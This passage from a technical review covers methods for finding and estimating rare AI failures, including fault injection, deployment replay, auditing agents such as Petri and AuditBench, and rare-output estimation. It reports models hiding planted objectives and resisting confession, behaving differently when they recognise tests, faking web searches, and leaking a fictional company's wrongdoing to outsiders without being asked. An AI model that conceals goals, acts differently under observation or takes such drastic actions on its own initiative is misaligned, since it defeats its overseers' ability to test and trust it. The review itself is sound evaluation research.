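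Wrong but plausible tool output deserves separate tests, because no error message warns the agent. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the responses an agent gets from its real tools, then reruns the agent with one of 12 kinds of fault. Calls that match the recording get the recorded response, so testers can reproduce a failure and check whether a fix works. Of five agents, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agents confidently using incorrect output.

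A silent failure can mean that an agent ignored contrary evidence or that it never had any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in 1,191 runs with injected faults. In one scenario, a booking tool falsely reports that it has changed a flight. An agent could notice by looking up the reservation before confirming the change to the customer. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, the agent should perhaps have checked earlier, but it didn't ignore evidence it had already seen.

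Few of these studies combine faults with other conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) crosses two fault levels with three levels of altered instructions, which could reveal an interaction, but it runs each combination only twice per task. Few of the studies test long sessions. Iannillo and colleagues stopped every run after at most 40 rounds and gave the models a context window of 16,000 tokens, so we can learn little from their results about faults late in a very long session.

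### Replaying real use

Forced conditions can be unrealistic. An injected timeout may come at a point where real tools never time out, and some models may recognise an artificial scenario as a test. Developers who have records of real use can replay those records instead.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test an unreleased OpenAI model on real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs, which gives a forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the developers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, with users' identifying details removed.

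Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where a misbehaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, a set of prompts chosen for their difficulty, was right in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was for a behaviour where the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

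Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. If the environments had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These differences are a particular concern for agents, whose behaviour depends on files and tools that may have changed since the original session. For coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a second language model simulate the tools. When this model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, another model found it nearly impossible to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The original session is especially useful for rare conditions because it lets the simulator reproduce temporary tool failures, which the researchers say often lead to misaligned behaviour.

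Replay keeps circumstances together as they occurred, so nobody has to assume they are independent. In 100,000 replayed runs, about 12 are triggered if the simulator preserves all three of the fictitious agent's circumstances, but none are if every replay starts in a clean sandbox with working tools.

Williams and colleagues suggest catching failures too rare to appear even in a large replay by sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias. This is straightforward when the condition is known. A million logged runs of the fictitious agent contain about 125 with all three circumstances, and the developers can choose to replay just those.

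### Weighting the results

To turn forced runs into an estimate of real risk, evaluators divide real use into conditions that don't overlap and together include everything. Every failure happens under exactly one of these conditions, so the overall failure probability is a sum:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_k P(\text{condition } k)\, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } k)$$

Replacing the unknown quantities with estimates gives the stratified estimate

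$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k \frac{f_k}{n_k}$$

Here w_k is the frequency of condition k in real use, n_k is the number of test runs under it, and f_k is the number of those runs that failed.

Suppose the evaluators test the fictitious agent in 900 ordinary runs and 100 forced ones, and the results match its true rates:

| | Ordinary | Triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in real use | 0.999875 | 0.000125 |
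| Test runs | 900 | 100 |
| Failures | 9 | 80 |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 1.00% | 0.01% |
| Contribution to the cost per run | 0.01 units | 0.10 units |

The weighted estimates, a failure rate of 1.01% and a cost of 0.11 units per run, are both correct. Without weights, the evaluators would report 89 failures in 1,000 runs, or 8.9%. For severe failures, the unweighted rate is 8%, which is 800 times the true rate. The unweighted rate depends on how many forced runs the testers included, and with 500 forced runs it would be 40%. Likewise, the drop that Iannillo and colleagues measured and the pass rates in Mazumder and Lia's study show how agents behave when something goes wrong, not how often users should expect failures.

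With weighting, an evaluator who knows the trigger's exact frequency needs only 25 forced runs, instead of a million runs from real use, to estimate the rate of severe failures to within 10%.

The trigger's frequency is rarely known, and any error in it carries over in full to the estimated risk. The fictitious agent's frequency of 1 in 8,000 assumes that the circumstances occur independently. If half of all long sessions include a timeout, the trigger is ten times as common, and the true risk is 1.01 units per run instead of 0.11. An evaluator who knows only that each circumstance holds in 5% of runs can conclude only that they all occur together in somewhere between 0% and 5% of runs. More forced runs don't narrow that range, because they only make the 80% estimate more precise.

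The remedy is to count how often the circumstances occur together in logs, which requires no new runs of the agent. The trigger would appear about 12 times in 100,000 logged runs, so the estimate of its frequency would have a relative standard error of roughly 28%. With a million logged runs, the error would fall to 9%.

Even a good count of how often a condition occurs can go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single release than between one release and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They recommend using recent traffic. A new agent may also change the frequencies, for instance because users trust it with longer tasks. To account for this, evaluators can report results for several plausible frequencies instead of one.

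The failure rate in forced runs may also differ from the rate in runs where the condition occurs on its own. For example, Iannillo and colleagues set their delays to 30 seconds by hand. If an agent can handle a 30-second delay but not a ten-minute one, the forced runs make it look safer than it is.

### Dividing the budget

Each forced run takes the place of an ordinary one, and the best division depends on what the evaluators want to estimate. In survey statistics, the standard answer is Neyman allocation. The variance of the stratified estimate is

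$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the outcome under condition k. If all runs cost the same, this variance is smallest when n_k is proportional to w_kσ_k. A condition deserves more runs if it is common or if its outcomes vary a lot.

With 1,000 runs of the fictitious agent, the two possible goals lead to very different divisions:

| Goal | w·σ, ordinary | w·σ, triggered | Best number of forced runs |
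|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.0995 | 0.00005 | less than 1 |
| Expected cost | 0.0995 | 0.05 | about 330 |

An evaluator who only cares about the average failure rate is right to ignore the trigger. To estimate the cost, the evaluator should force the trigger in about a third of the runs. The standard error is then about 0.005 units, compared with 0.32 for 1,000 runs drawn from real use. Reaching the lower error without forcing the trigger would take about 4.5 million runs.

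These figures again apply only if the frequency is known. If it is estimated from a million logged runs, the uncertainty in that estimate adds an error of about 0.009 units, nearly twice the error from the test runs. Reading additional logs would then reduce the total error more than running additional tests.

Neyman allocation also requires a rough idea of how often the agent fails under each condition, which evaluators don't have at the start. It makes sense to spend the first forced runs finding out which conditions cause failures at all, and to use the formula for the rest of the budget. With 700 such runs, evaluators could try 350 combinations twice each, which would catch most triggers as strong as the fictitious agent's, or 50 combinations 14 times each, which would also catch most triggers that cause failure only 20% of the time. The longer list makes more sense when evaluators have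 many vague suspicions, and the shorter one when a few conditions would be especially harmful.

Forced runs are useful even when they reveal no severe failures. Suppose a different agent completes 30 runs under the same trigger without a severe failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% for its failure rate under the trigger. Since the trigger occurs in 1 in 8,000 runs, the average loss from these failures is at most 0.0125 units per run. After 1,000 clean runs from real use, the limit was 3 units, or 240 times as high, but it covered severe failures from any cause, while the 0.0125 limit covers only those under this trigger. Some ordinary runs are therefore still useful, even to an evaluator who cares only about severe failures, because they may include conditions that nobody listed.

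## How can unknown triggers be found?

Forced runs test only the conditions that somebody has listed, and it takes many ordinary runs to reach the rest. Evaluators can instead search for failures by scoring each run on how close it came to one and using the scores so far to choose the next run. In random sampling, earlier results don't affect the choice of later runs.

How much this helps depends on the score. Suppose the fictitious agent's evaluators can switch on any three of 100 circumstances at a time, which gives 161,700 combinations, and don't know that a tool timeout, a long session and exposed credentials are the ones that matter. If the score records only whether a severe failure occurred, all but one of the combinations score the same, so the evaluators have nothing to guide their search. If the score also rises with each correct circumstance, perhaps because a judge notices the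 agent taking an interest in the credentials, they can find the three one at a time in at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 runs, ignoring chance variation.

### The most likely path to a failure

Almost any system fails if its circumstances are bad enough, so a search that rewards only failure can return absurd scenarios. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

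The search takes place in a simulator. At each time step t, a program chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a turn by one of the pilots. Given the simulator's current state s_t, the disturbance has a probability p(x_t | s_t). Among all the paths that end in a failure, the program looks for the one that maximises

$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

It learns by trial and error from a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

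The miss distance d is how close the two aircraft came, which lets the program distinguish a near miss from an uneventful flight. The sum of the log probabilities is the log of their product, so maximising the total reward also maximises the probability of the path. This works as long as R_E is large enough that any failure earns a higher total reward than any near miss.

With this reward, each of the fictitious agent's three circumstances would subtract about 3 points, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The full trigger would subtract 9 points and a failure that needed five such circumstances would subtract 15, so the trigger would score higher. But the reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. The agent's ordinary failures are 100 times as common as its severe ones, so the search would return an ordinary failure unless the evaluators counted only severe ones.

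Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Using 2,000 simulated runs of each encounter, they found near collisions in 18 encounters. They found none using random simulation with the same computing time. Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft were turning towards each other and also crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded to the first instruction.

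The encounters behind the 18% started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then selected the worst plausible manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor, TCAS, doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 such encounters, and 39 in which TCAS fails but ACAS X doesn't. AI developers could use the same method to look for triggers that affect a new model but not the previous one.

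*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues had used a tree search, which tries out sequences of disturbances and spends more time on the promising ones. In the driving simulations, a neural network trained to choose the disturbances found failures that were more likely to occur, and it used less computation than the tree search.

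All of this requires the probabilities p(x_t | s_t). For the two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues took them from a statistical model of radar data covering the whole US airspace, but no comparable model exists for coding agents.

### Learning where failures begin

A surrogate model is a statistical approximation of the system under test that runs much faster. Evaluators fit it to the runs they have already made and use it to choose the next one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate, which predicts the outcome at each untested point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

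They start from a set of conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe, and look for pockets of failure inside it with a more realistic simulator. The next test goes to the point x with the lowest value of

$$S(x) = |m(x) - 0.5| - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

Here m is the predicted outcome, with 0 for safe and 1 for failure, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is the weight given to the uncertainty. If κ is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1, a point with a prediction of 0.5 scores −0.1 and a point with a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.3. The first point is the better choice because its score is lower. The method therefore concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and on regions where the surrogate is uncertain. It also picks some points at random, in case the surrogate has missed a region.

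Once the surrogate has located the failures, the researchers sample more heavily from the region around those failures. They still take part of the sample from normal operation, and they correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the failure rate.

In one case study, a car with adaptive cruise control followed another car that braked. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², while the realistic one allowed only 3 m/s². Collisions occurred in 0.845% of the supposedly safe starting conditions, in a thin strip along the edge of the set. In the other study, a small drone had to stay within a range of heights. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million samples, the targeted method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling. The gain was small, and the region the surrogate learned left out some of the failures.

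The collisions in the cruise-control study are also fairly common, about 85 times as common as the fictitious agent's severe failures. The rarer a failure is, the more runs the surrogate may need before it has an example to learn from. DNV adds that the resulting guarantee depends on how well the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality.

A Gaussian process also works best when neighbouring points have similar outcomes. This is a reasonable assumption for speed and distance, and perhaps for the length of an agent's session. It is much less clear which prompts count as neighbours, since adding one word can completely change a prompt's meaning.

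### Agents that write the scenarios

Language models can vary a scenario without any numerical coordinates. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name in which a language model acts as the auditor. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. The auditor then talks to the model under test, playing the user and making up the tools' responses. If one approach doesn't produce the behaviour, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcripts on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instructions.

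In the first published trial of Petri, five auditor models each ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, which gave 555 transcripts per model. Five judges then scored every transcript. Petri mainly saves researchers' time. One evaluation had taken more than an afternoon to build by hand, and recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes, although a second attempt tends to be quicker.

One finding shows how a search can supply the factors for a sensitivity analysis. In some transcripts, models working inside a fictional company reported its wrongdoing to outsiders. After reading transcripts from one model, the researchers picked four factors that might explain this and varied them in controlled tests. Models reported more often when they worked autonomously, when the company's leaders were involved and when the wrongdoing was real. Dramatic hints in the documents had a measurable effect on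 only two models. Some models also reported companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Petri's auditors are better at varying a scenario than at inventing one. Anthropic found that they need specific instructions and that people still have to come up with the ideas. If nobody writes a seed about a coding agent with unreliable tools, the auditors are unlikely to find the fictitious agent's trigger. A larger seed library makes such gaps less likely, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181.

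Bloom, a related tool, is for evaluators who know which behaviour worries them but not what triggers it. It takes a behaviour a researcher specifies, generates scenarios that might produce it, and measures how often and how severely it occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). *Bloom* reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. To check the tool, Anthropic compared ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to show one of ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model showed the quirk about as often. The check shows that Bloom can measure a behaviour someone has already named, which is easier than discovering one.

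### Trained investigators

Researchers can also train a model to search for triggers. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li first trains an investigator model to work backwards from a behaviour to prompts that might produce it, then uses reinforcement learning to make its prompts more likely to succeed. Such searches tend to return the same few prompts, so each further round of training encourages prompts unlike the earlier ones. The investigators had a success rate of 100% on the harmful behaviours in AdvBench and 85% at producing hallucinations. A clean result on AdvBench's fixed prompts is therefore weak evidence that a thorough search would find nothing.

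Transluce, a non-profit research lab, measures how common a behaviour is using investigators trained to write realistic prompts that produce it. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce has tried the investigators on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

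A general inequality shows how a search can yield a lower limit. Let p be the distribution of prompts in real use, q the distribution of the investigator's prompts, and r(x) the elicitation probability of prompt x. Then

$$\ln E_p[r(x)] \;\geq\; E_q[\ln r(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the behaviour's true rate. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the investigator's prompts differ from real ones. An investigator therefore gets a high limit by finding prompts that elicit the behaviour and resemble real ones.

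Suppose an investigator gives the fictitious agent only triggered runs, which otherwise resemble real use. The first term on the right is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and the divergence is ln 8,000 ≈ 8.99. The limit is e^(−9.21), or 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the true rate of severe failures. If the investigator also always includes an irrelevant circumstance that occurs in 5% of real runs, the limit drops to 1 in 200,000, which is still valid but 20 times too low.

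A lower limit of this kind can show that a failure is common enough to worry about, but not that it is rare. The limit is also unreliable if p is a poor model of real prompts.

In July 2026, members of Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour found by automated searches. Patterns of this kind often appear only after widespread use. The searches were productive, but the total doesn't show how many patterns they missed.

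Some methods avoid searching through prompts. Goodfire exaggerates the differences between a model before and after its final stages of training, so that rare behaviours learned in those stages appear more often in samples. Anthropic has fine-tuned models to report in plain language what they learned in training. Both methods require more access to the model than an outside tester usually has.

### Tests with a planted behaviour

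Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* recommends this test for checking whether an audit caught everything.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which describes a test with human auditors. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from 19% to 99%.

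A much larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. It used four models for each behaviour, combining two kinds of training data (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

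With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which had an auxiliary model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Adding transcripts from Petri instead lowered it slightly from the 35.5% baseline, to 30.9%. The hardest group of models had been trained on example conversations and with the stronger method against confessing. On this group, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

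The auditor usually had more trouble with narrow triggers than with broad ones, but there were clear exceptions:

| Planted behaviour | When it appears | Success with conversation alone | Success with an added tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | always | reliable | – |
| Withholding information to protect animals | when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri transcripts |
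| Deferring to users | when users are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri transcripts |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | when the topic is specific legislation | 1 of 16, on one model | 15 of 16 with the best tools |
| Giving only positive feedback | when the user is an Anthropic researcher | rare | 29 of 32, on two models |

The auditor nearly always found the concern for animals, even though its trigger is fairly narrow. It mostly missed the habit of deferring to users when they are wrong, which happens much more often than users threatening animals. Detection probably depends on how often the trigger comes up in the auditor's own conversations, and an auditor looking for hidden values may well ask about animals. The behaviours also differ in how subtle they are, so these cases can't isolate the effect of a narrow trigger.

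The auditors found the excessive praise for Anthropic researchers by using a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. This worked because the planted behaviour had left traces of its trigger in the model. A trigger that arises by accident, like the fictitious agent's, might leave no traces. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

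None of the 14 behaviours, as described, requires several unrelated circumstances at once, so the success rates probably overstate the chances of an auditor with the same tools and budget against the fictitious agent. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better.

### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They couldn't tell whether those encounters were safe or the search had missed something. As with the red-teaming campaigns in Kaur's example, a failed search is easier to interpret if evaluators know its detection rate. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and assume that follow-up checks would rule out any false leads. If the search has detection rate D, the chance that remains after it finds nothing is

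$$\frac{0.1\,(1-D)}{1-0.1\,D}$$

With the success rates from AuditBench, this gives:

| Detection rate | Remaining chance of a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| 94% (protecting animals) | 0.7% |
| 58% (best tool, all behaviours) | 4.5% |
| 35.5% (conversation alone, all behaviours) | 6.7% |
| 6% (AI regulation, one model) | 9.4% |

Repeating the search helps less than the average detection rate suggests. If every behaviour had a 35.5% chance of detection, five independent searches would find 89% of them. But each search has only a 6% chance of detecting the scepticism about regulation, so five would find it only 28% of the time. Repeated searches mostly find the easily detected behaviours again, so evaluators would learn more from a different method.

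A search also finds mainly what its instructions and scores favour. Petri's default seeds largely concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor transcripts from those seeds, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used the questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. It then missed some behaviours that it would normally have found. Scores also vary when the same judge scores the same Petri transcripts twice, and Anthropic found that the correlation between the two sets was typically between 0.75 and 0.85.

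### Triggers that never occur in use

A search can also find a trigger that no user will ever produce. Several of the near collisions in Lee and colleagues' study required a pilot to fly aggressively against an instruction or accelerate suddenly towards a passing aircraft. The researchers judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots get an early warning that the simulator left out. However, a search of three-aircraft encounters found cases in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none got out of the way, a fault the developers already knew about and were working on.

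Aviation experts could make these judgements by looking at the flight paths. For language models, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, suggests checking how often a triggering context occurs in real user data, or in simulated users when real data is unavailable.

Auditors don't write like users. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditors with a million real chats and found that the auditors asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. A trigger that depends on this style might never occur outside a test.

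### Models that recognise the test

An unrealistic scenario can also hide failures. If a model recognises a test and behaves more carefully than usual, a search may find no failures even under conditions that would normally trigger them.

For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic measured how often ten models stated in their output that they were being tested. It rewrote the seed instructions to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced such statements by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes the typical Claude model still said it was being tested about half as often as before.

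The rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most models, perhaps because recognising the test had made little difference to their behaviour. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet of how much the changes affected this unspoken recognition.

Some cues that a scenario is a test are hard to remove. Anthropic distinguishes cues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool responses, from cues in the task itself, such as giving the model unusual authority. Evaluators can correct cues in the environment, but cues in the task are often what the test is about. This is a particular problem when searching for rare triggers, because the search deliberately targets unusual situations, which may look like tests however carefully they are written.

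Greater realism also made some results harder to interpret. When the researchers made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, by placing them later in the conversation and among ordinary material, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the opportunity. Runs in which a model misses the opportunity are weak evidence of good behaviour, as are runs in which an injected fault never occurs.

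## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

A search can find a failure without showing how often it occurs. The simplest way to estimate the rate is plain sampling, in which evaluators run the agent n times under normal conditions and divide the number of failures by n. If the true rate is p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

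Since np is the expected number of failures, evaluators need about 100 failures for a relative error of 10%. The fictitious agent fails severely in 1 in 10,000 runs, so estimating that rate with this precision takes about a million runs. For a failure that occurs once in a billion runs, evaluators would need 100 billion runs.

Several methods need far fewer runs, but each replaces some of the runs with an assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong even though it looks precise.

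### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of run x in real use, and let h(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution q(x) changes nothing:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) = E_q\big[w(x)\,h(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Evaluators can therefore draw runs from the proposal distribution q and count each failure as w(x) failures instead of one. A failure that is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failing run that p can.

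For the fictitious agent, the evaluators might switch on each of the three circumstances in half of the test runs, independently of the others:

| Circumstances present | Share of real runs | Share of test runs | Weight per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 12.5% | 6.859 |
| One | 13.5% | 37.5% | 0.361 |
| Two | 0.71% | 37.5% | 0.019 |
| All three | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 0.001 |

About 112 of 900 test runs are triggered, and about 90 of those end in a severe failure. Each of these failures counts as 0.001, so the estimated probability is 0.09/900, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling needs a million runs for the same precision.

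The evaluators only had to know that the three circumstances were worth varying, not that their combination was dangerous. But the weights and the trigger rate both depend on the assumption that the circumstances are independent.

A proposal that works well for one type of failure can estimate another less accurately than plain sampling. Estimating the agent's rate of ordinary failures from the same 900 runs would give a relative error of about 81%, compared with 33% for plain sampling, because most ordinary failures happen in runs that this test rarely includes.

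The ideal proposal would produce only failing runs, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Practical methods should try to approximate this proposal, since nobody can build it exactly without already knowing the failure rate.

### How a poor proposal gives a confident underestimate

Suppose the agent also fails severely whenever a project file is corrupted, which happens in 1 of 2,000 real runs. The true rate of severe failures is then about 6 in 10,000. The evaluators don't know about this second trigger. They start most test runs from a clean template, so only 1 in 20,000 test runs has a corrupted file.

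They have a 96% chance of seeing no corrupted file in 900 runs. In that case, they will report a rate of 1 in 10,000, give or take 10%, when the true rate is six times that. If they repeat the test, they will most likely get the same answer and become more confident in it.

In the other 4% of tests, at least one corrupted file appears. A single one can raise the estimate above 7%, because a run that the proposal makes too rare has a very large weight. The method is still correct on average, but only because a few enormous overestimates balance many underestimates.

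The weights should average 1, which gives a partial check. Here the missing runs would lower the average by only 0.0005, while chance alone moves it by about 0.07. The check can detect when a proposal neglects a large part of real use, but not when the neglected part is small and dangerous.

### Searching for rare inputs

For a model that reads text, the circumstances are the words in its input, and there are far too many combinations to set by hand. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a simple version of the problem and introduces a benchmark for it. The models always choose the highest-scoring next token, so only the input is random. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight random sources, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. The rare event is the model outputting one particular token.

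The true rates came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Up to 256 target tokens were chosen for each source of inputs, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling and build the proposal automatically. One of them scores every possible token at every position by how much it would raise the target's score, according to a linear approximation. It then makes the helpful tokens more common:

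$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

Here s_i is the score of a token at position i, and T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. The method draws new inputs from q, updates the scores and repeats. Because it treats each position separately, it can miss combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that favours the target only when the last two input tokens are the same. The fictitious agent's trigger would cause a similar problem.

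The other method takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, it visits inputs more often when they give the target a high score. This method can account for combinations of tokens. The position-by-position method did better on models with one layer (one round of processing inside the network), and the random walk did better on models with four. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models relying more on interactions between tokens.

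Both methods give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one input that produces the target. Finding one is sometimes practically impossible, even when the probability is easy to estimate. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. We can still estimate the probability of any particular hash by treating the hashes as random.

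### Recombining internal activations

Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition is designed to estimate the probability without finding an example of the failure. For each of n random inputs, it records the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input) just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits these activations into part a, which lies along a direction chosen because it matters for the target token, and part b, which is everything else. Combining every a with every b gives n² artificial sets of activations, and the method counts how many of them would produce the target token.

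Suppose the model outputs the target only when a and b both take extreme values, and each does so for 1 in 1,000 inputs. If a and b are independent, the target's probability is 1 in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about ten extreme values of a and ten of b, but most likely no input with both. Pairing every sampled value of a with every sampled value of b gives 100 million pairs, of which about 100 produce the target, so the estimate is about 1 in a million, which is correct.

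The estimate in this example is too low if a and b tend to be extreme together, and too high if they rarely are. The method makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes. The split also has to be fairly even, because if the target depended on a alone, recombining would be no better than plain sampling.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, recombination did better on average than plain sampling but worse than either search method. When they gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. They conclude that the limiting factor is the independence assumption, which more samples can't correct.

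### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a run's score s has to pass a threshold L_K for the event to occur, and the lower thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on lead up to it, then

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\,P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\cdots P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

For the fictitious agent, the steps could be a tool timeout, a long session, exposed credentials and finally the failure itself:

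$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.0001$$

Suppose the evaluators make 2,000 runs for each step, continuing only from runs that passed the previous step. Each 5% estimate then has a relative error of about 10%, and their product has an error of about 17%. With the same 8,000 runs, plain sampling would produce 0.8 severe failures on average, and its error would be over 100%. In practice, the splitting error would be somewhat higher, because runs that continue from the same point resemble each other.

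*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations. The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations and measures how close the target token comes to having the highest score in each. It keeps the 40% that come closest, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and randomly moves the copies without letting them fall below the cutoff for that 40%. Repeating this about 23 times is enough to reach an event with a probability of 1 in a billion.

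The random moves need a distribution of plausible activations, which Parulekar and Liu fit to about 65,000 real examples. The method therefore estimates how often the target would occur under the fitted distribution, and it may reach activations that no actual text would produce.

### Why the best method depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination tended to overestimate, particularly for these tokens. Splitting came closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low.

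To compare such different errors, evaluators have to decide how bad each one is. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

$$r - \ln r - 1$$

When the estimate is far too low, r is large and the penalty grows almost in proportion to it. When the estimate is far too high, the penalty grows only with the logarithm. Parulekar and Liu use a family of penalties that includes this one and also one that treats both directions equally. (They add a small correction so that an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty.) Without that correction, the two penalties compare as follows:

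| Estimate is wrong by a factor of | Equal penalty, either direction | Unequal penalty, too high | Unequal penalty, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 3.6 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 59.3 | 5.9 | 992.1 |

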